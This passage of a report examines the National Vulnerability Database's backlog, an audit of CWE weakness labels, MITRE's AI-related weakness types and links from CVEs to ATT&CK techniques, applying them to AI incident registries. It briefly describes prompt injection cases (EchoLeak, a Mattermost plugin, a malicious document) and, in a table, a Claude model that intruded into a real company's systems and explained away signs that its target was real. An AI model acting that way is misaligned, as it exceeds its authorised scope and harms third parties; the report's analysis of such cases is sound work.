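NIST's lawyers objected that the inspectors had left out important context. They wrote that the lapse coincided with the spread of AI and a rapid rise in discovered vulnerabilities, and that submissions grew 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Submissions did rise, but that doesn't explain the lapse in 2024 very well, because a full team could have handled nearly twice as many records as were then arriving. The lawyers also disputed the finding that the head of the responsible division was unwilling to ask for more money. They said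 the division had asked and received one-time sums of about $2.3 million and $2 million, which didn't cover the gap. The inspectors kept their finding. On either account, the NVD lost a major funder and its only contractor within months and had no reserve.

By late 2026, the growing number of CVEs had become the larger problem. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that more than 67,000 CVEs had appeared that year by September 18, and that forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of December. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had already passed 100,000 by mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, roughly 16,000 CVEs a month appeared between those dates, more than three times as many as NIST handled in its best month up to 2025.

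### Why each record took so long

Until March 2025, NIST's analysts had to complete every field before they could publish an enriched record. If the product list was unfinished, they couldn't publish a finished severity score and weakness type, even though some readers could have used those right away.

NIST's system also had no way to show that data came from another source. This became a problem in May 2024, when CISA started its own enrichment program, Vulnrichment, which did nearly all the same work. NIST would not use CISA's data because readers would have thought that NIST's analysts had produced it. NIST was right not to present CISA's work as its own, but it took until March 2025 to finish updating the system, and the backlog grew in the meantime. By the end of 2025 the two agencies, which used the same contractor, had duplicated at least 21,000 enrichment tasks, at a cost to NIST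 of about $200,000. NIST's lawyers pointed out that CISA had started the second program, which they said duplicated NIST's legal mandate. That may be true, but CISA's data was still public and free to use.

Two fields took about 80 percent of the analysts' time. The slower one was the applicability statement, a machine-readable list of affected products and versions, like the version range NIST added for the Cisco utility. Analysts build these statements from a dictionary of standard product names, which only NIST maintains. At the time of the inspectors' evaluation, a vendor who wanted to add a product to the dictionary had to send an email, which an analyst processed by hand. Some vendors tried to write their own statements, but even large companies got the format wrong, and the analysts had to redo them. CISA stopped producing these statements in December 2024, partly because they took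 so long, which left NIST as the only government source.

The other slow field was the severity score, and the inspectors doubted it was worth the effort. They drew 72 vulnerabilities at random and assigned each one to two of three in-house cybersecurity specialists. The specialists were able to analyze 69 of them, and the two scorers agreed on 8 of those, or 12 percent. An AI model was about as inconsistent.

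This test was demanding because a match required the same answer on all eight ratings behind a score. If two people agree on each rating 77 percent of the time and the ratings are independent, they will match on all eight only 12 percent of the time. Their scores may still often be close, because different answers can produce similar or even identical scores.

The specialists were also not NVD analysts. NIST replied that its analysts get several months of training and that all their scores are double-checked. It argued that the inspectors' result supports central scoring, because if scores depend on the scorer, people who compare flaws from different vendors are better off with a single scorer. The inspectors concluded instead that a second score is poor value when a vendor, who may know things that are not public, has already supplied one. The test cannot settle this disagreement, because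 it included no NVD analysts.

Abandoning severity scores would not have solved the problem for long. Analysts spent more than half of their time on applicability statements and less than 30 percent on scoring, so dropping scoring would have raised their output by at most 43 percent.

A slow process does less damage if the most urgent records go first. NIST did put flaws from the KEV catalog ahead of others, but it never told its analysts how quickly to finish them. The inspectors chose one weekday as a reasonable limit and checked 226 exploited vulnerabilities against it. NIST missed that limit for 34 percent of them, or about 77. NIST has said that its backlog contains no KEV flaws because it always prioritizes them. That can be true even if the inspectors are right, since a record finished after a week is late but no longer in the backlog. NIST has since adopted a goal of one business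 day, according to its *CVEs and the NVD Process*.

### Enriching fewer records

NIST accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations, although its lawyers called the draft report incomplete and unfair. On April 15, 2026, before the final report came out, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It now enriches only those affecting the exploited, federal and critical software described earlier, and labels the rest "Lowest Priority".

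NIST also moved all waiting records published before March 1, 2026 out of its queue and into a "Not Scheduled" category, to revisit as resources allow. This was honest, since NIST was unlikely to get through them, but a smaller backlog after April doesn't show that anyone enriched the records it removed. NIST also used to reanalyze every record that was changed after enrichment, and now does so only when it knows of a change that materially affects its own data.

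Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a record. This helps a security team that already knows about a flaw and wants better data on it, but it does much less for a team that relies on NVD data to learn which flaws affect its machines, because that team won't know which records to ask about.

The new queue will grow too. CISA added 324 flaws to its KEV catalog in 2026 up to November 27, compared with 224 in 2025 (KBY Technologies, *CISA KEV 2026*, 2026). NIST should easily manage that rate of about 30 a month, but the critical software category is harder to keep small because it includes software that runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data.

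NIST seems to regard selective enrichment as a temporary measure. In August 2026 it published a request for information on modernizing the NVD, with 30 questions and a deadline of October 13 (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). It asked how the NVD could work better with vendors' advisories and other outside sources (Health-ISAC, *H-ISAC TLP White Hacking Healthcare August 13, 2026*, 2026). It also asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). The last two had taken most of its analysts' time.

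### Who should supply the data

A central team can apply one standard to every vendor, and it sometimes improves on what the vendor supplied, as NIST did with its weakness label for the Cisco flaw. NIST also has a legal duty to assign severity metrics to flaws in open-source software, though the inspectors read the law as letting it choose how. But a central team's capacity grows slowly. NIST needed about six months to fully train a new team, and in late 2026 the number of new CVEs seems to have doubled in less time than that.

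CISA wants the CNAs to do more of the work. According to ExecutiveGov, it plans minimum standards that would require every record a CNA publishes to include a severity score and a weakness type. By August 2025, nearly 80 percent of participants in the CVE program were supplying severity scores. CNAs know their own products, and more of them can join as the number of flaws grows. But they may also want their flaws to look less serious than they are. NIST's officials raised this worry with the inspectors but offered no evidence of biased scores.

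CISA set out its broader plan in September 2026 in a white paper on a "Quality Era" for the CVE program. The paper defines quality in terms of governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures include the share of records that meet set criteria and how often records need correcting after publication. Mascellino notes that CISA attached no targets or deadlines to these measures. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said many of the measures could be calculated today but nobody publishes them.

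Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on another way of naming software products, made a more damaging criticism. He told Starks that a large and growing share of new CVE records has no machine-readable product identifier, and that nothing in the white paper would change this. Alrich has a stake in the matter, but the inspectors' figures support his concern. The fields CISA plans to require from CNAs are scores and weakness types, but analysts spent most of their time identifying products.

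The CVE program has also had trouble getting CNAs to follow existing rules. Some put several vulnerabilities into one CVE, which makes it hard to tell which one a score or link refers to. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) from September 2 record a plan to change "should" to "must" in the relevant rule. The board also wants a series of steps for CNAs that don't comply, from a notice and retraining to possible removal. A database that relies on outside contributors will need a similar procedure, which also takes staff time.

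Automation is the third proposal, and NIST has begun to build it. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool to help with enrichment, and says that NIST is revising its specifications for product names. In September NIST held a webinar on an AI agent workflow for the NVD, announced in NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). AI is also much of the reason why so many flaws now turn up, so it would be odd to process them all by hand. (The next section looks at how well software assigns weakness types.)

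An AI model can rate a flaw in seconds, but when two trained people rate the same flaw differently, someone still has to decide what counts as correct. The inspectors' test of a model is weak evidence about current models, which have improved quickly. Checking records is an easier place to start. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, suggests that software look for missing information and duplicates and validate the data, while experts handle disputed and unusually complex cases. It also suggests that CISA lead on exploited flaws and NIST supply the product data for them.

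These remedies suit different fields in a record, so a database can combine them. Vendors are well placed to say which versions they have fixed, software can check whether a product name is in the dictionary, and analysts can spend their time on claims that neither vendors nor software can be trusted to make alone.

### Planning the queue of an AI registry

Applying this to AI registries is a matter of inference, since the figures above come from software security. The arithmetic is the same for any queue, though:

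backlog next month = backlog now + arrivals − capacity

The result can't fall below zero. Capacity is the number of records the editors can finish in a month, which is their available hours divided by the hours each record takes.

In this example, with invented numbers, a small AI registry has two editors, who each have 80 hours a month for new records. A complete record takes one editor four hours: half an hour to describe the event and identify the system, an hour on the cause, half an hour on techniques, an hour on mitigations and an hour on a severity rating. Together the editors can finish 40 records a month, which is also the number that arrive.

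| Month | Backlog at start | Arrivals | Capacity | Backlog at end | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | Nothing |
| February | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 | One editor is away |
| March | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | She is still away |
| April | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | She returns |
| May | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | Arrivals rise |
| June | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 | Nothing |
| July | 60 | 50 | 64 | 46 | The editors cut the time per record |
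| August | 46 | 50 | 64 | 32 | Nothing |
| September | 32 | 50 | 64 | 18 | Nothing |
| October | 18 | 50 | 64 | 4 | Nothing |

In April the registry is back to normal, but the backlog does not shrink. A team with just enough capacity for new records never clears the backlog left by an interruption, however short. The NVD's analysts were generally keeping up with new records before February 2024, but that pace was not enough to recover after they stopped for three months.

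In July the editors stop rating severity themselves, which saves an hour per record. They also start with the cause given in the developer's report, when there is one, and name the developer as its source. This saves another half hour on average. A record now takes two and a half hours, so they can finish 64 a month.

Suppose that at the end of June they had promised to clear the backlog in four months. They would have needed to finish 65 records a month, the 50 new ones plus 15 of the 60 waiting. Even with the faster process, they would have been four records short at the deadline, so they should work out the required monthly rate before announcing a date.

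**Estimating arrivals.** An editor should count all submissions, including the ones she rejects, because reading those takes time too. She should first decide what counts as one record, since that changes the count. Publication figures may be too low. The AI Incident Database published about 34 incidents a month between September 2024 and March 2026, but people may have reported more events than that. The editor should also expect growth. CVE submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. A similar rise would take the invented registry from 50 arrivals a month to about 66, more than its new capacity of 64.

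People also confuse the number of new vulnerabilities with the size of the backlog. The inspectors projected that 60,000 new vulnerabilities could be reported in 2026, but ITIF took this to mean that the backlog could reach 60,000 by the end of that year. Most of the new vulnerabilities would not add to the backlog if analysts kept working at their usual pace.

An average of four hours per record doesn't show that some fields take far longer than others. An editor could record the minutes she spends on each kind of link across twenty or thirty records. In an AI registry, causes and mitigations will probably take the longest, because evidence for both is hard to find. Later corrections also take hours, as when Anthropic revised its account of the Claude break-ins.

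**Editors should handle urgent records first.** In June, an editor who takes records in order of arrival will reach a new one after about six weeks. If 10 of the 50 new records are urgent, she can finish those in the first days and let the others wait. The urgent group needs a written definition and a time limit, which NIST's analysts lacked. Simply copying the KEV catalog would put exploited flaws first and leave biased models, and other hazards without an attacker, at the back of the queue permanently. A better rule for AI might rank records by whether the harm is continuing and whether a reader could do something about it now. The editors should still keep a few hours a month for the oldest records, or they will never reach some of them.

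**Publishing partial records.** Each description takes half an hour, so the editors could publish descriptions for all 50 new records after 25 hours of work, within about the first week of the month. Readers could then find and cite every record while the editors were still adding links. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* makes a related proposal, that the CVE program separate issuing identifiers from other work on vulnerabilities. A reader might mistake an unfinished record for a complete one and conclude that no mitigation exists, so unfinished fields must look different from empty ones.

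**Crediting outside sources.** The software should record who supplied each field from the beginning, because adding this later can delay everything else, as it did at NIST. An editor can then accept a developer's account of a cause, or a researcher's suggested technique, without vouching for it herself. If a contributor proves unreliable, she can find everything that person supplied and check it. CISA is moving in this direction with its Authorized Data Publishers, organizations that may add information to CVE records written by others, and plans to expand the arrangement. Outside contributions still take time to check, so in the invented registry, using an outsider's account of a cause saves half an hour rather than the full hour.

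The editors should also publish monthly counts of new records, finished records and the backlog, and explain which records they count as backlog. The inspectors surveyed cybersecurity professionals who had signed an open letter complaining about the NVD. Of those who answered, 90 percent were dissatisfied with how often NIST reported on the backlog, and 75 percent relied on the NVD less than before. The respondents had already complained, so the figures may not hold for users in general. But they had some reason to complain. Two of the status counts on NIST's public dashboard were wrong from at least March to July 2025, and NIST never announced a new date for clearing the backlog after it missed the first one.

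## Classifying records by cause

Finishing records on time helps little if their weakness types are wrong. MITRE asks labelers to choose the most specific type that fits and to avoid types that only describe what an attacker gains. This is hard because people who report flaws tend to write about the damage, and the mistake that caused it may be visible only in the code.

### A reused number labeled as a data leak

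Pion DTLS is a software library that encrypts network traffic. One of its encryption methods, AES-GCM, needs a new number, or nonce, for every message. If a nonce repeats with the same key, an attacker can work out a second key, used to authenticate messages, and then forge messages. Older versions of Pion picked nonces at random, so repeats were possible. *CVE-2026-26014*, an entry in OSV, a database of open-source flaws, lists upgrading to a fixed version as the remedy.

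The Pion CVE is labeled CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information". *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that the label should be CWE-323, "Reusing a Nonce, Key Pair in Encryption". The flaw exposes a key, but only because a nonce is reused. A developer who relied on the label might search in vain for a place where the program hands out private data. A researcher counting nonce mistakes would find 93 CVEs under CWE-323 in CIRCL's database, but would miss this one.

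The severity score has the same slant. It lists high damage to confidentiality and none to integrity, even though, according to the description, attackers can spoof data.

The CWE-200 label, which Nong and colleagues call the NVD's, seems to have come from GitHub, the CNA for this flaw, since OSV's copy of GitHub's record already contains it. An "NVD label" in their audit is best understood as any label that appears in the NVD, no matter who chose it.

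### How CWEAgent checks a label

The audit, from August 2026, uses a tool called CWEAgent. A model trained on existing labels would have learned the mistakes that Nong and colleagues wanted to find, so they instead had a language model rewrite MITRE's definitions of all 842 weakness types allowed as labels. The rewritten definitions share a format, which they call seclometry, with eight fields, including the root cause, the conditions that trigger the weakness, the security rule it breaks, and the neighboring types that people confuse with it.

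For each CVE, one AI agent collects evidence from the description, the vendor's advisory, the patch and the vulnerable code, and fills in the same eight fields. A second agent narrows the 842 types to a short list and scores each candidate from 0 to 100. If the result is uncertain, it sends the first agent back with a specific question, such as whether the patch changes how the program calculates a size or only adds a check. The agents can repeat this for up to three rounds. Neither agent uses the existing label.

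A separate model, the Arbitrator, then compares CWEAgent's choice with the NVD label. If they differ, it classifies the difference as two defensible choices, an NVD label that contradicts the evidence, or a CWEAgent error. Without this step, every difference would look like an NVD error, even when one weakness type is a broader version of the other.

On a test of 100 CVEs, CWEAgent chose exactly the right type in 85 cases and a defensible one in 92. GPT-5.4-mini, the small model that runs its two agents, got only 46 exactly right when it had to answer in a single step, and the larger Claude 4.6 Opus got 74. Most of CWEAgent's advantage therefore comes from looking for evidence and comparing candidates one at a time. But the test was easier than the real task, because two of the researchers had kept only CVEs whose NVD label they both considered clearly correct, which removed the contested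 cases.

The Arbitrator had its own test of 100 cases and decided 90 correctly. It missed 8 of the 50 known errors in that test.

### What the audit found

Nong and colleagues ran CWEAgent on 15,556 open-source CVEs from 2017 to 2026 whose fixes are public on GitHub.

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CWEAgent chose the same type as the NVD | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The two types overlap, and both fit | 3,890 | 25.01% |
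| The NVD's type is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| The NVD's type contradicts the evidence | 564 | 3.63% |
| CWEAgent was wrong and the NVD was right | 2,380 | 15.30% |

The last row is easy to overlook because the paper's abstract leaves it out. By the Arbitrator's count, about 96 percent of the NVD's labels were acceptable, so it would be wrong to cite this audit as showing that half of them are wrong.

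CWEAgent was wrong about twice as often here as in its test, where it gave an indefensible answer in 8 of 100 cases. An increase of roughly this size is to be expected, since the test had no contested cases. People reviewed only the 564 labels in the fourth row, so the other figures depend on the Arbitrator.

Acceptable labels can still be unhelpful. For 2,536 of the CVEs, the label is a type that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labeling vulnerabilities, usually because it is too broad. The best-known example is "Improper Input Validation", which linked the F5 flaw to too many attack patterns. Such labels seldom contradict the evidence, but a reader has to open the patch to learn what went wrong. They also can't count as exact matches, because CWEAgent chooses only among the types MITRE allows.

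Nong and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that label quality has declined. The share of labels that contradict the evidence rose from 1.6 percent for CVEs from 2017 and 2018 to 4.2 percent for 2019 to 2023, then fell to 3.5 percent for 2024 to 2026. They also cite the growing share of CVEs in the last row, but they define those as CWEAgent's errors.

### The 434 confirmed errors

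Two researchers checked all 564 suspect labels against the patches and advisories. They confirmed 434 as errors, or 2.8 percent of all labels in the audit, and judged the other 130 defensible. They reported the errors to the NVD, which acknowledged them. The true number of errors is probably higher, because the Arbitrator misses some and nobody checked a random sample of the labels it accepted.

The confirmed errors fall into six patterns.

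| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence in place of the cause | 23.1% | Pion: exposed information, when the mistake was a reused nonce |
| The right family but the wrong member | 21.3% | CVE-2022-1160: writing past the end of a memory buffer, when the program only read past it |
| The wrong interpreter for malicious input | 19.5% | CVE-2026-28211: injection into a database query, when the program ran the input as Python code |
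| The wrong kind of access failure | 15.3% | CVE-2024-25618: missing authentication, when the login worked but could attach to another person's account |
| A discouraged type from the wrong branch | 10.3% | CVE-2023-0565: "Business Logic Errors", when the program failed to check a language setting |
| An unsupported type beside correct ones | 7.8% | CVE-2024-25639: command injection, added to two correct labels for cross-site scripting |

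A few errors about file handling fit none of these. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.)

Many of these errors are understandable. The description of CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, mentions a "heap buffer overflow" without stating whether the program read or wrote past the end of the buffer. The output of a memory-checking tool and the patch both show which it was, but a careful labeler who read only the description could easily have chosen the wrong type.

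Later changes can also make a record worse. CVE-2024-42477 had the correct label, an out-of-bounds read, when it was published. Three days later, an enrichment step added "memory leak", apparently because the flaw leaks the contents of memory. In CWE, however, a memory leak means that a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. For CVE-2024-25618, the CNA's label was right and NIST's was wrong, and the record still has both. An editor who always trusted the newest or most official label would have chosen the wrong one in these cases.

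A short list of replacements would fix few of these errors. The 434 errors involve 384 different corrections, about 95 percent of which occur only once, and the ten most common corrections together would fix only 11.5 percent of the errors. In four cases out of five, the right label is in a different family from the wrong one.

The one correction that stands out, from out-of-bounds write to out-of-bounds read, shows another problem with replacement rules. The audit includ 344 CVEs labeled as out-of-bounds writes. About 21 of those labels contradict the evidence, while 162 match CWEAgent's choice exactly. A rule that changed them all to out-of-bounds reads would break far more labels than it repaired, so a person or a program has to check the evidence for each flaw.

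### Which labels deserve more trust

The audit found no sign that people label the most dangerous flaws more carefully. At every level of severity, 49 to 54 percent of labels matched exactly and 3.1 to 3.8 percent contradicted the evidence. For the 241 flaws with published exploit code, 3.7 percent of labels contradicted the evidence, about the same as for the rest.

The CNA that assigned the CVE is a better guide. The rate of exact matches varied by roughly 70 percentage points across CNAs. Among the larger ones, the security company Wordfence had exact matches for 84 percent and Red Hat, which sells Linux software, for 39 percent. But the labels differ mainly in precision. Only 2.5 percent of those on Red Hat's CVEs contradicted the evidence, which is below average.

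Some of the gap may also reflect the kinds of flaws each CNA handles. Wordfence specializes in WordPress websites, where cross-site scripting is common. That flaw is one of the easiest to label, and 89 percent of its labels matched exactly. Nong and colleagues use the kinds of flaws to explain differences between projects and programming languages, but they don't report a similar check for CNAs. If a registry stores the source of each label, an editor can still use it as a rough guide to which records to check first.

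Nong and colleagues also simulated how much CWEAgent could help with the NVD's backlog. Three people with security knowledge took a median of 4.2 minutes to label a CVE, and CWEAgent took about one minute. The simulation started with a backlog of 27,000 records, added 3,500 a month, and compared one person with one copy of CWEAgent, each working 160 hours a month. The person would label about 2,300 records a month and fall further behind, while CWEAgent would label about 9,300 and clear the backlog in about five months.

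Some assumptions in the simulation are too favorable to CWEAgent. The simulation assumes 3,500 new records a month, which is less than a quarter of the rate in late 2026. On the other hand, software doesn't have to stop after 160 hours. The simulation also leaves out the time people would need to check CWEAgent's answers, although Nong and colleagues want people to make the final decision. Product lists and severity scores took most of the analysts' time, so even instant, perfect weakness labels would have raised their output by a quarter at most.

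### When two databases disagree

Researchers studied disagreement between databases long before anyone measured error on this scale, because disagreement is much easier to count. Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020) say in *Cleaning the NVD* that they looked for inconsistent entries and assumed that the underlying data were correct.

Alfasi, Shapira and Bremler Barr (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities*, compared the NVD with Red Hat's database. Among CVEs that had a weakness label in both, 44.3 percent had different labels. That is about twelve times the share of labels that the 2026 audit found to contradict the evidence. The two studies covered different sets of CVEs, but most of the gap probably comes from disagreements in which neither label is wrong. For example, the NVD labeled CVE-2023-38545 "out-of-bounds write", while Red Hat used CWE-119, a broader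 type that covers access outside a memory buffer's bounds. Alfasi and colleagues also note that Red Hat considers only its own products, while the NVD considers every affected product. Weakness labels were missing from 25 percent of records in the NVD and 42 percent in Red Hat's database.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, July 2026) investigated why such disagreements arise, though for severity ratings rather than weakness labels. For 44,180 CVEs rated by both the NVD and a CNA, it counted how many of the eight ratings behind each score differed. For 194 of 266 CNAs (73 percent), the typical CVE had at least one difference. The median was three differences for VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database, while the software company Oracle agreed with the NVD most closely.

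Zhang and colleagues showed their results to the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts, and grouped the answers into eight explanations for why ratings differ. Six are human error, short descriptions, information that only the CNA has, reasoning published only in a separate list of questions and answers, ambiguous rules, and different ideas of which attack to score when a flaw allows several. A seventh is differences in weakness type or affected product. The last is that both ratings can be right. For example, a company that ships Linux with an extra security feature turned on may correctly rate a flaw as less serious than the original program's developers do.

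Missing context can also make consistent ratings look inconsistent. Microsoft often reuses a description for several flaws, and Zhang and colleagues found 207 groups of identically described flaws with different ratings. When they also required the flaws to share a weakness type and product, 75 such groups remained.

Agreement among raters does not prove that their rating is right. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had carried out an attack on runC, a program that isolates other programs from the rest of a computer, to rate the flaw behind it. The NVD, Red Hat and the Linux company Canonical all rated the flaw as requiring no existing privileges. The analysts rated the required privileges as "high" because their attack had required full control of the isolated program's environment. A majority vote would have overruled the analysts, even though they were the only people known to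 have tried the attack.

Measured disagreement can also fall without anybody resolving it. After January 2025, the share of CNAs that typically differed from the NVD fell from 48 to 16 percent. But both figures count a CVE as agreement if only the CNA has rated it, so agreement will seem to rise if the NVD rates fewer flaws itself. Better descriptions may also have reduced disagreement, since the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20 percent to 2.4 percent.

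### The weakness types MITRE offers for AI

Headlines about AI systems often mention data leaks. A data leak is an outcome that can come from a stolen password, a badly configured server or a chatbot that follows a stranger's instructions. The description "the system treated untrusted text as instructions" names a cause, which gives a developer something to change.

MITRE's weakness type for roughly this cause, *CWE-1427*, covers products that build prompts in a way that a language model can't distinguish the user's text from the developer's instructions. MITRE allows it as a label, but warns that jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause. In the same entry, MITRE advises developers to treat outside sources, such as Wikipedia, as potentially malicious. An editor could therefore argue for or against applying the label to EchoLeak, in which the instructions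 arrived in an email.

The advice is harder to follow for MITRE's *CWE-1426*, which covers products that fail to check a generative model's output. MITRE discourages using it as a label because people often misinterpret it and its definition may change. In the April 2025 version, MITRE suggests CWE-77, "Command Injection", for most prompt injection attacks. CWE-1427 already existed by then and would usually be the better choice because it is a narrower type under CWE-77.

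This matters for one of the errors in the audit. CVE-2024-25639 let a malicious document manipulate an AI assistant's answer so that a harmful script ran in the user's browser. Nong and colleagues count the label CWE-77 as an error because the flaw involves no operating system command. But anyone following MITRE's suggestion for prompt injection would have chosen that label. It is at least debatable whether the label is an error, and people who label AI flaws will meet many more cases like it.

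MITRE attributes this to AI security research focusing much more on attacks, their effects and possible defenses than on the underlying weaknesses. Many flaws reported as prompt injection may be familiar injection flaws in which the malicious input passes through a model first.

Similar flaws can receive different labels. GCVE's *CWE-1426*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists a flaw in an AI plugin for the messaging program Mattermost, and GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists one in the software development platform GitLab. Both flaws could let an attacker extract private data through prompt injection. The different labels could be right, because the causes may differ. According to the Mattermost description, the cause was that the plugin did not restrict which internet domains the model could contact, but neither of the two AI types describes that very well.

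Few people have used these labels so far. GCVE lists 19 CVEs under CWE-1427, the latest from August 2026, and three under CWE-1426. MITRE's *CWE-1434* covers badly chosen model settings, such as a "temperature" so high that a coding assistant recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker can then publish a malicious package under the invented name. When MITRE added this type in 2025, it knew of no clear example among CVEs. It suspects this is because reports focus on the harm and outside researchers often can't see the settings.

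MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of weaknesses related to AI products now gathers the relevant types in one place. CWE 5.0 also lets editors record that two types overlap. MITRE expects to need this only in uncommon cases, although the audit found overlap between the competing labels for a quarter of the CVEs it examined. Many of those pairs are probably a broad type and a narrow one, which CWE could already connect. All of these types concern security, so a registry that covers biased models or chatbots that give bad advice will need to add some causes of its own.

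### A procedure for labeling causes

The audit's methods suggest a procedure for AI records, although nobody has tested it on them.

1. Collect the evidence before choosing a label, and before looking at anyone else's. Nong and colleagues trusted the patch most, then the advisory, then the description. For an AI record, system logs, the developer's own investigation and experiments that reproduce the behavior should count for more than a news article.
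2. Write down the consequence in its own field. This is usually the easy part, and many readers will search for it.
3. Write down the cause in a separate field, as specifically as the evidence allows. If several conditions contributed, list each one with its own evidence, and remove any that has none.
4. If the evidence doesn't show the cause, choose "cannot tell" and note what would settle the question. An editor who has to pick something will be tempted to restate the consequence.
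5. Give hard cases to a second reader, who should choose a label without seeing the first one. A case is hard if two causes seem to fit, if outside sources disagree, or if the only evidence is a news report.

Four records from earlier in this section and report would look like this.

| Record | Consequence | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider could obtain a company's data | Copilot treated text in an email as instructions |
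| Mattermost plugin | A user could extract data from private servers | The plugin did not restrict which domains the model could contact |
| Claude Opus 4.7 break-in | An intrusion into a real company's systems | The test environment had internet access by mistake; the model explained away signs that its target was real |
| Sentiment model | Results depend on which country a sentence names | Cannot tell; an examination of the training data might help |

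If the two readers still disagree after discussing a case, the registry should publish both labels with the reasons for each, because publishing only one would hide a useful disagreement. The second reading takes little time. If a registry receives 50 records a month, one in five is hard, and a second reading takes half an hour, it adds five hours of work a month.

The two reviewers in the audit agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 when they sorted the Arbitrator's test cases and 0.87 when they checked the suspect labels. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers were classifying software flaws with public patches, so these figures don't indicate how well two people would agree on the cause of an AI incident they know only from the press. Krawczyk and colleagues noticed inconsistent labeling in the AI Incident Database, which is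 a reason to expect less agreement there.

Any registry can measure how well its editors agree. Suppose two editors label the same 50 records separately and agree on 40, when they would have agreed on 20 by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (40 − 20) / (50 − 20), or about 0.67. The ten records on which they differ are more useful than the score because they show which definitions need rewriting. Even when the score is high, the editors may both have believed the same misleading article.

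## Connecting hazards to attack techniques

Developers can act on a well-labeled cause, but defenders work from ATT&CK techniques, so a flaw that isn't linked to a technique is hard for them to use. In software security, few flaws are linked to techniques, though how few depends heavily on which catalogues are used to connect them.

### How many flaws lead to a technique

In 2024, Othman and colleagues followed the links on MITRE's pages between ATT&CK, CAPEC, CWE and individual flaws (CVEs). They could connect 685 of 295,604 CVEs, or about 0.2 percent, to a technique. Those CVEs were linked to 100 of the 625 techniques and sub-techniques then in ATT&CK.

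The 0.2 percent partly reflects how many examples MITRE's editors chose to include, so it is weak evidence that nobody knows how attackers would exploit the other 99.8 percent. In a later study, *From Attack Descriptions to Vulnerabilities*, Othman, Rimawi and colleagues (2025) repeated the count and reached 610 CVEs. They noted that MITRE's CWE pages list only some CVEs as examples of each weakness, and MITRE states on the pages that these lists are not complete. Together the pages list 1,405 CVEs, so this route could never have reached more than half a percent of all CVEs, even if every weakness type led to a technique.

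The Cisco flaw reached ATT&CK by another route, through the weakness type in its NVD entry. BRON, a graph of the same catalogues by Erik Hemberg and colleagues, also uses the NVD's weakness types, so it doesn't depend on MITRE's examples. A student project at the University of Ottawa gives an idea of the difference in scale. Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, started from NVD records since 2020, followed the links from weakness to attack pattern to technique, and added some expert links. They ended up with about 191,000 pairs of a CVE and a technique. (Their data has 191,740 CVEs with usable descriptions, so they may have counted CVEs rather than pairs.)

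Most of these pairs are indirect links, so they have all the problems described earlier. Radaideh and Khreis call the pairs weak labels and use them only to train a model. They also criticize graphs such as BRON for handling new disclosures poorly. In these graphs, a new CVE has no route to a technique until someone assigns it a weakness type. Better weakness labels would not fix everything. In the 2024 count, 382 of CAPEC's 559 attack patterns had no link to ATT&CK, and sometimes the weakness doesn't lead to the right pattern, as with the flooding flaw CVE-2018-18442.

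The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense had experts link exploited flaws directly to techniques. The version that Radaideh and Khreis used has 806 links for 419 CVEs in the KEV catalog, or nearly two techniques per flaw. That is fewer CVEs than even MITRE's pages connect, but each link is an expert's judgment about that particular flaw. CISA also adds flaws to the catalog faster than experts link them. It added 548 between January 2025 and late November 2026, more than the 419 that the experts' links cover.

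The number of flaws connected to attack techniques is in the hundreds by one route and possibly above a hundred thousand by another. An AI risk registry that publishes the share of its records linked to a technique should state whether people made those links directly or software inferred them.

### From similar wording to a suggested link

Software can also compare the wording of two records to suggest links that no catalogue contains. Othman and colleagues' method is typical and has five steps.

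1. Collect the description of a technique and the descriptions of all CVEs, and remove web addresses, citations and stray symbols.
2. Convert each description into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A sentence transformer, a language model trained for this purpose, calculates the numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The best model in the study uses 768 numbers per text.
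3. Calculate how similar the technique's vector is to each CVE's vector.
4. Rank the CVEs by similarity and keep those that score above 60 out of 100.
5. Have a person read the remaining candidates and decide which links are real.

The usual measure in the third step is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two descriptions can be similar even if they share few exact words. For example, the description of ATT&CK's sub-technique of emailing a malicious attachment resembles the descriptions of several old CVEs that let an attacker disguise a file's type or show a misleading download window.

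Models like these can still overlook technical terms that a security specialist would notice immediately. Ciavotta and colleagues therefore added a keyword search to their tool, ThreatLinker, which links CVEs to CAPEC attack patterns. The keyword score is the share of the words in a pattern's name that also occur in the CVE description. The tool recognizes common abbreviations, so "SQLi" in a description counts as a match for "SQL Injection". The total score is

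0.3 × similarity of meaning + 0.7 × keyword score

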